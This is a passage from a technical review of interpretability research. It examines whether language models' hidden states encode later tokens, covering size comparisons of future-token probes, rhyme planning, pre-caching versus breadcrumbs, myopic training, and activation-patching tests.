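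Larger models are also more certain about what comes next. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* found that the number of candidate tokens making up 99% of a model's next-token probability fell consistently with model size. Suppose a small model gives "New" a probability of 60% and a large one gives it 90%. The large model puts less probability on other continuations, so "York" should be easier to decode from its state, even if it has computed nothing extra about "York". Greedy output can bias the comparison in favor of small models, because they tend to repeat themselves more and repeated text is easy to predict.

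If probes are scored only at positions where the model predicts the next token correctly, each model is scored on different text. Suppose a small model is right at 50% of positions, and a larger one is right at the same positions plus another 10%. The probe for d = 2 succeeds at 40% of the shared positions for both models, but at only 15% of the larger model's extra positions, which are harder. The larger model then scores (0.5 × 40% + 0.1 × 15%) / 0.6 = 35.8%, compared with 40% for the small model. It seems to hold less information, although the probe is equally accurate for both models at the positions they share.

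### The second token in Pythia and Llama-3

The clearest size trend is in the marginalised prediction, which combines a model's probabilities over all possible tokens in between. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* computed it at d = 2 for several sizes of Pythia and Llama-3, and top-5 accuracy rose with size in both families. Accuracy was higher for German-to-English translation than for open-ended text, probably because the German sentence determines much of the English one. The open-ended test used ten texts written by GPT-4o, so every model was scored against the same text. With only 200 predictions per model and task, small differences between neighbouring sizes are weak evidence of a real difference.

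This trend says little about single hidden states, because the marginalised prediction runs the model again for each possible next token. A model that is better at predicting one step should also be better at predicting two. The four Pythia models that the researchers fine-tuned on translation fit this explanation closely:

| Model | Top-5 accuracy, next token | Squared | Marginalised top-5 accuracy, d = 2 |
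|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 82.7% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| Pythia 1B | 84.7% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 86.6% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 88.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |

Top-5 accuracies don't have to multiply in this way, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, better next-token prediction could explain nearly all of the rise at d = 2.

The extra heads are closer to a probe, because they predict the token at d = 2 from states the model has already computed. Each head's accuracy is divided by the marginalised accuracy, which serves as the reference. The last column gives the same ratio for the best result from fine-tuning the model and its heads together.

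| Model | Head on frozen model | Marginalised | Share, frozen | Share, fine-tuned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 50.0% | 68.2% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 1B | 59.0% | 73.0% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 57.3% | 76.0% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 60.7% | 77.7% | 0.78 | 0.86 |

On the frozen models, accuracy rises by almost 11 points from the smallest model to the largest, but the share shows no clear trend. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 predictions, so the interval around each frozen share is about ±0.05, and wider if predictions for neighbouring tokens tend to be right or wrong together. The share doesn't visibly fall with size in either column. The paper suggests that larger models specialise in the next token earlier and discard information about later ones, but if this effect were strong, the share should fall as models get larger.

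The heads also grow with the model's width. Each is a full transformer layer, with roughly 12 times the square of the width in weights, or about 13 million for Pythia 410M, 50 million for both the 1B and the 1.4B model, and 79 million for the 2.8B model. Accuracy follows the same pattern. It rises by 9 points from 410M to 1B, where the head quadruples in size, and doesn't rise from 1B to 1.4B, where the head stays the same size. The rise in accuracy could therefore come from the heads as easily as from the hidden states.

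The paper also lists a learning rate 25 times lower for the largest model (6 × 10⁻⁶) than for the two smallest (1.5 × 10⁻⁴). If that isn't a misprint, the largest model's head may have learned too little in its roughly 3,100 training steps, which would make its share too low.

The heads can also use the states of the German words, so their accuracy doesn't show what a single state contains. The results also cover only translation, which makes later tokens unusually predictable.

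### Other decoders on models of different sizes

The closest thing to a size comparison with small decoders comes from work on faster text generation. *L-MTP* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller and a larger model from each of three series: Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 12B). The researchers froze each model and trained perceptrons to predict several later tokens in its own answers to mathematical, coding and general questions. They report lower accuracy for the larger model in every series.

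This is some evidence that later tokens don't become easier to decode as models grow. But each model wrote its own answers, so the targets differ, and a larger model's answers may be more varied. Liu and colleagues also used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every model, which may suit some sizes better than others.

*CLP* (Xie and Zhou, 2026) reports a much steeper fall for perceptrons on frozen Qwen2.5 models, from 60% accuracy at 0.5B to between 14% and 18% at 1.5B and 7B. These figures are hard to trust. The whole fall happens between 0.5B and 1.5B, and accuracy then stays about the same at 7B, although that model is almost five times larger. Elsewhere, the paper reports 58% accuracy for the 1.5B model with heads that predict further ahead, which should be harder. The 60% is also twice what the linear probes reached on GPT-J at d = 2, where Pal and colleagues had kept only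 the easier positions.

By contrast, *Direct Multi-Token Decoding* (2025) hypothesizes that larger models encode "richer anticipatory information" in their states. Its method reuses a model's last eight layers to produce several tokens without rerunning the lower layers each time. With the same configuration, Qwen3-4B kept more of its original benchmark performance than the 0.6B and 1.7B models. But the eight reused layers are also wider in the 4B model, so they may do more of the prediction themselves.

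*Hydra* (2024) trained draft heads on frozen Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. It reports generation speed and tokens produced per step, but not the heads' accuracy at each offset, so that accuracy can't be compared across model sizes.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* repeated its mutual-information measurement on a model with 0.3 billion parameters, more than twice the size of those in its main experiments. The curve kept its shape on the artificial grammar, but the measurement is only relative, so the larger model's states could still contain more information at every distance.

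### Rhyme words across three families

Ma and Rui ran their rhyme probes on 14 models from three families. For each model, they report how much more accurate the probe at the line break is than the probe one token later, at the layer where this difference is largest.

| Family | Sizes tested | 95% interval includes zero | Interval above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 32B | 0.6B to 8B | 32B |
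| Gemma-3 | 1B to 27B | None | All sizes |
| Llama-3 | 1B to 70B | 1B to 8B | 70B |

In Gemma-3, the advantage of the line break grows from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. Ma and Rui conclude that this advantage is an emergent property of larger models.

The subtraction solves part of the probe-size problem because both probes have the same number of weights and use the same 1,000 training couplets and 200 test couplets.

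Choosing the best layer slightly favours larger models because they have more layers to choose from. If errors at different layers were independent, the largest of 62 errors would exceed the largest of 26 by about 0.4 standard errors on average. The standard error is at most 5 points, so this difference is at most about 2 points, far too little to explain the growth in Gemma-3.

The more serious problem is that the difference can grow with model size even if the line break becomes no more informative. Suppose the probe at the line break is right for 50% of couplets in both a small and a large model, while the probe one token later is right for 39% in the small model and 12% in the large one. The difference then grows from 11 to 38 points. A larger difference could therefore mean either that larger models hold more information about the rhyme or that they concentrate the same amount at the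 line break. Comparing accuracy at the line break across model sizes would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Small models also rhyme less often. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen3 models complete 985 first lines. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and the smallest models failed much more often. If a model ends the second line with a word that doesn't rhyme, knowing that the first line ended in "fright" does little to predict that word, so a probe has less to detect. Ma and Rui's small models may therefore score low because their output depends less on the rhyme. Comparing models only on first lines that every model in the family completes with a rhyme would reduce this problem.

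The intervals also do not establish that the advantage appears suddenly, because a slow, steady increase would produce much the same results. An interval that includes zero is compatible with a real difference of several points, and Llama-3 has no model between 8B and 70B.

### Features for a later word in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for information about later words using transcoders instead of trained probes. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate the small per-position network in each layer. Each uses 163,840 features, most of which are zero on any given input. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises. For example, one feature might respond to texts about accountants and make the word "accountant" more likely.

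Hanna and Ameisen's main test resembles a future-token probe at d = 2. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", so at "is", the noun that determines the article begins two tokens ahead. They used 458 such prompts, 105 of which require "an".

All five models, from 0.6B to 14B, were right in more than 80% of the cases that require "a", the more common article. Only the 14B model was also right in more than 80% of the "an" cases. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between.

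Hanna and Ameisen found a similar progression when they counted the features at "is" that raise the score of the planned noun or respond mainly to texts containing it. On the "an" examples, the two smallest models had few of these features active. The 4B and 8B models had many more when they chose correctly than when they didn't, and the 14B model had many in both cases. Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

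These results are good evidence that larger Qwen3 models hold more usable information about the noun at d = 2 in this construction. The transcoders might miss more features in the larger models, because they have the same number of features for every model while the hidden state is five times wider at 14B than at 0.6B. That bias would work against the observed trend.

A small model can fail to anticipate a word and still work it out later. In another task, the models had to continue a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Small models wrote "are" but then produced the correct number. A probe for "1" at "there" might fail on such a model because the model computes the answer only when it has to produce it. Larger models may do some of this computation earlier, which would raise probe accuracy at d = 2 even if small models can do the same arithmetic.

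The effect of size also depends on the task and training. For the choice between "el" and "la" in Spanish, accuracy on "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60%, and few features for the coming noun were active. Qwen3 models without instruction tuning did slightly better on "an" than tuned models of the same size, which were used in the main tests, but much worse on "is".

In rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen traced how each model arrived at the rhyme in up to 100 successful couplets. The larger models usually showed little sign of a planned final word when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that indicate the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

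In a test for longer planning, the rhyme features at the end of the first line were replaced with those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the words before the rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words had, so the models carried the sound forward without preparing the line for a particular word.

Rhyme probes give limited evidence about the effect of model size, because a probe can sometimes predict the right word from a state that encodes only its sound. The sound "-ight", for example, narrows the candidates to "night", "light", "sight" and a few others, and the probe can predict the most common one. Higher accuracy in a larger model may therefore come from a clearer representation of the sound rather than an earlier choice of word.

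Some circuits in the 14B model contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit. However, even the 14B model produced the word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent in only about 10% of outputs.

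### Properties of the whole response

Model size may matter differently for predicting broad properties of a text than for predicting exact tokens. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small perceptrons to predict properties of a model's response, such as its length or which animal would appear in a story, from the hidden states of the prompt alone. They compared ten models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

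The probes were more accurate on larger models within each family, but size did not predict accuracy across families. Probes could be less accurate on a larger model from one family than on a smaller one from another. Differences in architecture or training evidently matter as much as the number of parameters.

The targets again changed with the model. Dong and colleagues left out the tests that predict whether an answer will be correct, because larger models were right so consistently that balanced data was hard to collect. They kept the tests that predict response length, but if the length of larger models' answers is more consistent, it becomes easier to predict from the prompt alone. A probe given only the words of the prompt would show how much of the increase this explains.

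The animal result was less clear in another model family, Qwen3, where scores did not rise steadily with size. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the probe on Qwen3, the 8B and 32B models scored near 0.6 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, while the other sizes stayed below 0.5.

The test sets were small, at roughly 120 stories per model, so differences of 10 points are uncertain. Each model's data included only stories with the four animals that model used most, so the probes for different sizes didn't always have to distinguish the same animals. Replacing the final prompt state with one from another story produced the other story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, which suggests that the models relied little on what the probes had found.

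### How to run a controlled size comparison

Pythia would be a good family for the missing experiment because its models share a vocabulary and training data. Wu and colleagues have already used Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters to study how much models prepare for later tokens. The test texts should be newer than the Pile, Pythia's training data, because larger models tend to memorise more of the text they were trained on.

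The comparison should test every model on the same positions in the same texts, without filtering for correct predictions. If a filter is necessary, it should keep only the positions that all the models predict correctly. A second run could use each model's own greedy output as the target, after removing repetitive continuations. If larger models scored higher only on their own output, it would probably be because that output is more predictable.

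A low-rank probe would keep the number of weights nearly constant across sizes. It first compresses the hidden state to r numbers and then maps these to token scores:

p = softmax(BAh + b)

A has r rows and one column per hidden-state dimension, while B has one row per token and r columns. Most of the weights are in B, whose size doesn't depend on the model's width.

| Probe | Pythia 70M | Pythia 2.8B |
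|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary probe | 26 million weights | 129 million weights |
| Low-rank probe, r = 256 | 13.0 million weights | 13.5 million weights |

The compression might discard more from a wide state than from a narrow one, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several values of r. The researcher should also tune the learning rate and check for undertraining separately for each model size.

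Comparing Pythia 1B with Pythia 1.4B is a useful additional check because both have hidden states with 2,048 numbers, although the smaller model has 16 layers and the larger has 24. Any ordinary probe therefore has the same number of weights for both models, so probe size can't explain a difference in accuracy. When comparing the full range of model sizes, researchers should probe layers at the same relative depths and choose the best layer on separate documents.

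The accuracies then need a common scale. Dividing by the marginalised accuracy, as in the Pythia calculation above, gives a probe credit for guessing frequent tokens. Subtracting the unigram baseline first avoids this:

share = (probe − unigram) / (marginalised − unigram)

Suppose the unigram baseline is 8%. A small model's probe scores 20% against a marginalised accuracy of 40%, and a large model's probe scores 25% against 50%. The simple ratio is 0.50 for both, but the corrected shares, which subtract the baseline from both accuracies, are 12/32 = 0.38 for the small model and 17/42 = 0.40 for the large one.

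The effect of predictability could be reduced further by comparing two models only at positions where they are equally confident about the next token. For example, if the larger model's probe still did better where both models give their top token a probability between 80% and 90%, the larger model's greater certainty about that token probably wouldn't explain the difference.

When accuracies are near 30%, detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes about 4,000 independent positions per model, or fewer if the models tend to be right and wrong at the same positions. But each size in a model family usually comes from a single training run, so comparing two sizes can't separate the effect of size from the peculiarities of those two runs, however much text is tested. A trend would be much easier to recognise with five or six sizes, ideally with repeated training runs at the smaller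 ones.

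## Testing whether the model prepares and uses the decoded information

Suppose a probe decodes "York" from the hidden state at "in" more often than any baseline does. The state then contains information about "York". But the model may not have computed this information for later use, and it may ignore the information when it writes "York" one step later. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

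| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode "York" from the state at "in" | Accuracy above suitable baselines on new text |
| The model computed the information there for later use | A comparison with a model whose training didn't reward later use |
| The model relies on the state when it writes "York" | A change in the output when a researcher alters the state |

Even high probe accuracy shows only that the information is decodable. The transplants by Pal and colleagues give slightly stronger evidence that GPT-J can use it, because inserting a state from "in" into a different prompt changes what the model writes next. But that prompt contains nothing else about the place. In the original text, GPT-J can attend directly to "Madison Square Garden" when it predicts "York", so it may not need the state at "in".

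### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for future information in a hidden state. In pre-caching, the model computes something at "in" because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict "New". In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict "New", and this also happens to help predict "York". Knowing that the Garden is in New York City helps predict both words, so a probe could find "York" in either case.

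The indirect correction that an error on "York" produces at "in" makes pre-caching possible. Write θᵢ for the model's weights as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The total correction is then

Σ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, summed over all pairs with i ≤ j

Wu and colleagues remove every term with i < j and call this myopic training. A myopic model still learns to read the state at "in" when it predicts "York", but an error on "York" no longer changes how the model computes that state.

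The myopia gap is the loss of a myopic model minus that of an ordinary one. If the gap is large, pre-caching matters for the task. A small gap means that breadcrumbs alone can do nearly as well, but an ordinary model might still pre-cache. It could use capacity to prepare for later tokens, improving its predictions of them only slightly more than it worsens its prediction of the current one.

### A task that requires storing values in advance

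Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should clearly help. The input at each of 64 positions is a random number xₙ and a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p. The model has to output

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if the coin shows heads, and yₙ = xₙ otherwise.

The value sin(10xₙ) is useful only at the ten positions after n. A two-layer transformer can solve the task by computing this sine in its first layer and adding up ten stored sines in its second. If it doesn't store them, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder for a small network.

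Linear probes on the ordinary model gave the results expected from pre-caching. After the first layer, the state at position n encoded sin(10xₙ) but not the sines of earlier inputs. After the second layer, it also encoded the earlier sines, all in the same direction, as would happen if the model stored their sum.

The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because it is linear and the correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is below 10⁻²⁰. This rules out the problem that control tasks are meant to detect in ordinary probing, where the probe may learn the task itself.

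The losses below are divided by p, so that they are comparable across columns. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary model still learned to store each sine at p = 0.01 (first column), where the chance that none of the next ten positions needs it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache even when the stored value is rarely useful. But the task makes any other solution very hard, so this result doesn't show how much language models pre-cache.

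### Myopic language models

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current token, with past states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to past states | 5.33 |

Access to past states lowers the loss by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28. The myopic model achieves 1.93 of this reduction, or 94%, although its training never rewarded a state for being useful later. Most of the benefit of past states in this model can therefore come from breadcrumbs.

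The model with a loss of 3.26 gets its past states from the ordinary model, so it can use all its own computation for the current token. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that preparing for later tokens only slightly reduces ordinary GPT-2's performance on the current one.

In a test on books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence but soon fell behind as more past tokens became available. Training on sequences longer than 64 tokens might therefore widen the gap and show a larger benefit from pre-caching.

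These are also losses, not probe accuracies. A more direct test for future-token probes would be to train the same d = 2 probe on both the ordinary and the myopic GPT-2. If "York" were as easy to decode from the myopic model, pre-caching would not be needed to explain the probe's success.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they concluded that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. The largest model they tested was small even by the standards of 2024, the year of this result.

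The Pythia trend is also harder to interpret because, unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned published checkpoints instead of training the models from scratch. Those checkpoints had already gone through ordinary training, so the gap partly measures how well a model adapts when further training stops rewarding pre-caching.

Each model was also adapted on 10 million sequences, but the batch size fell from 512 for the smallest models to 64 for the largest, so the 14M model took about 19,500 training steps and the 2.8B model about 156,000. Both kinds of training used the same settings at each size, so the gap between them at any one size is a fair comparison, but the gap's growth with model size may be partly due to the change in settings.

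### Later tests of pre-caching

Information about a later token can have a third origin, which Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. Suppose that at "New", the model needs weights that retrieve the city from "Madison Square Garden". The model also applies those weights at "in" and may retrieve the city there, even if nothing at "in" or later uses the result.

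Rofin and colleagues tested the explanations on small transformers. In one task, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. During the first half, knowing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help predict the next one, but the model needs this information later. Myopic models couldn't learn the task.

Rofin and colleagues blocked circuit sharing by giving the two halves separate weights. Linear probes were worst at detecting whether the previous token was "A" in models that combined separate weights with myopic training. Allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing improved detection. Myopic training alone is not enough to show why a probe succeeds, because it leaves circuit sharing in place.

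They also studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For board squares that don't affect the next legal moves, they estimated how much pre-caching and circuit sharing had each pushed the model towards its final representation during training. The 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, so circuit sharing probably contributed more, although the intervals overlap slightly. Information that is useless for the next token can evidently arise without the model preparing it for later.

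In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting the next token and storing information for later tokens compete within the same hidden state. They inserted an extra position after every token. The token's own position stores information for the rest of the text, while the extra position predicts the next token and can be read only within a 64-token window.

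This design lowered the loss at all five sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. The growing improvement might suggest that the competition gets stronger in larger models. A control with the same extra positions, but with both jobs combined there, shows otherwise:

| Improvement in loss | 53M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| From the extra position, with both jobs combined | 0.021 | 0.048 |
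| From also separating the two jobs | 0.021 | 0.020 |

Only the benefit of the extra computation grows with model size. The benefit of separation stays at about 0.02 at every size, which is some evidence that storing information for later makes next-token prediction slightly worse. It doesn't support the idea that this effect grows with size, although larger models could pre-cache more without making next-token prediction any worse. Most of these figures come from a single training run per size, but Monea and colleagues repeated the comparison three times at 131 million parameters and the difference remained.

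### How the training objective affects probe accuracy

If pre-caching depends on the training objective, changing that objective should change how well probes work. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* tested this with the same kind of linear probe on models trained in different ways. All the models learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The set-up follows *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), with 2.7 million stories of at most 256 tokens and a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens.

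| Training objective | What the model learns to predict, besides the next token |
|---|---|
| Next-token | Nothing further |
| Multi-token | Several later tokens, each with its own output head |
| Joint multi-token | Several later tokens, each given the ones before it |
| Belief state | The token just before an ending, given that ending and the beginning of the text |
| Next-latent | Its own next last-layer state, given the next token |

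The researchers then froze each model and trained 20 probes on it, one for each offset d from 1 to 20. With hidden states of 768 numbers, a probe has about 768,000 weights. If the probes used every position in a batch, 20,000 steps gave each one about 1.3 billion training examples, counting repeats. A lack of training data is therefore very unlikely to explain the results.

The paper compares the cross-entropy loss of probes on each model with that of probes on the next-token model. At d = 1, the probes did worse on the multi-token, joint multi-token and belief-state models. On the two multi-token models, they also got sharply worse as the offset grew. Probes on the next-latent model matched those on the next-token model at d = 1 and did best at long range, up to 20 tokens ahead. Both results held whether the next-latent model was trained to predict one or eight states ahead. The paper shows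 the size of these differences only in plots.

The text and the type of probe were the same throughout, so neither more predictable text nor a larger probe can explain the differences. Two models can predict the next token equally well in this test and still differ in how much information about later tokens a linear probe can decode. A probe result on a single model therefore depends on how that model was trained as well as on the text.

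The probes used the last-layer state in the next-token and next-latent models, but the state just before the output heads in the multi-token model. Each head is another transformer layer, so some of the information about the next token may become linearly readable only inside the head. This could partly explain the multi-token model's poor result at d = 1.

The next-latent objective also acts directly on last-layer states. It may have made the model compute more about later tokens, or it may only have kept information in the last layer that a next-token model holds in its middle layers. Probing every layer of both models would distinguish these possibilities.

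Better long-range decoding also wasn't clearly associated with better performance on other tasks. In an arithmetic puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, with training that covered eight steps ahead, the next-latent model solved 58.7% of problems and the multi-token model 57.3%. The next-token model solved 33.1%. In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on web text, the best next-latent version averaged 59.2% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for next-token training. These are different models from the probed ones, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to treat probe accuracy as a measure of planning ability.

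### Replacing the state at the line break

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a hidden state by replacing it and seeing whether the output changes. Ma and Rui did this for rhyming couplets with activation patching. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and replaced one hidden state with the state from the same line ending in "fear". If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the patch had redirected the rhyme.

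In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the line break was most effective at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of completions (95% interval: 48% to 78%). Replacing the state at the last word, "fright", worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where replacing the line-break state became more effective. Later layers therefore seem to read the rhyme from the line break.

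The test used only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions each, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. Choosing the best of 62 layers may also have raised that rate slightly. But a second method with more data supports the result. Ma and Rui added the average difference between the states for two rhyme sounds to the state at the line break, and in layers 30 to 40 this redirected 85% to 95% of rhymes.

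They also traced how the rhyme reaches the line break. An attention layer consists of parallel parts called heads, and a few heads in layers 28 and 30 attend strongly from the line break to the last word. When they replaced only the information that five of these heads carried from "fright" to the line break, they redirected 57% of completions. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

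The other models gave a very different result. The table shows the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the states of all layers at one position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |

Probes decode the rhyme from the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B too, but replacing the state there has almost no effect. A probe can therefore decode information from a position even when the model does not rely on it there.

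After a null result at one position, the model may still use the information at another. In these models, the effect comes from the last word of the first line, "fright". When the model reaches the end of the second line, it can attend back to that word to find the rhyme, so a copy of the rhyme information at the line break makes no difference.

The model might still use the copy at the line break as a backup. In the patching test, the line break points to "fear" while the last word still points to "fright", so the test shows only which one the model uses when both are available. Blocking attention to the last word would show whether the model can use the line break when it has to.

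The null result for Qwen3-0.6B is weak evidence about which position the model uses, because even replacing the last word redirected the rhyme in only 1% of its completions. The Gemma-3-12B result is more informative, since replacing the last word redirected the rhyme 90% of the time and replacing the line break never did.

Ma and Rui note that a successful patch may influence the output even if the model wouldn't have used that position in an ordinary run. This is less likely for Gemma-3-27B, because patching the last word loses its effect around layer 30. Because Ma and Rui score the rhyme, their test also doesn't show that the model had settled on a particular word such as "appear".

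### When does a decoded token count as planned?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a definition of planning that requires both decoding and influence on the tokens in between. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors into many separate features. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions:

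- Future-token encoding: the model's output layer ranks the later token among the top few when it decodes the feature's direction.
- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later token, and the later token disappears from the output.

A feature at "in" might encode "City" in the continuation "New York City". If suppressing the feature changed the continuation to "the middle of Manhattan", all three tokens would have changed, so the feature would qualify. If the model still wrote "New York" but then failed to write "City", the feature would not qualify.

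Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "habit", but no group of features met both conditions. Because the features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word, Nainani and colleagues describe this as improvisation. They contrast it with earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which suppressing the features for "rabbit" at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" instead.

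The same small model did meet the conditions in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by their second element, which in Python means writing an index of 1 near the end of the line. Eight tokens before that index, when the model was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote "1" and failed the task. In other cases, the later token was already in the prompt, so the researchers couldn't tell planning from copying and left those cases undecided.

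This strict definition can miss information that the model uses. For example, a model might store "City" at "in" and read it two steps later without any effect on "New" or "York". Wu and colleagues would call this pre-caching, but it wouldn't count as planning under this definition. Taken literally, the definition also can't apply at d = 2, because no token lies between "New" and "York".

For d = 2, a patching test could keep the next token the same instead. "Princeton University is located in" also leads to "New", but then to "Jersey". A researcher could take the state at "in" from this prompt, put it into the Madison Square Garden prompt, supply "New" and measure whether "Jersey" becomes more likely. To link any change to what the probe decodes, the researcher could replace only the part of the state that the probe uses to tell "York" from "Jersey", and compare the effect with that of an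 equally large change in a random direction. If patching had no effect, the model might still be getting the location from the words "Madison Square Garden", so the researcher would next patch the states at those words too.
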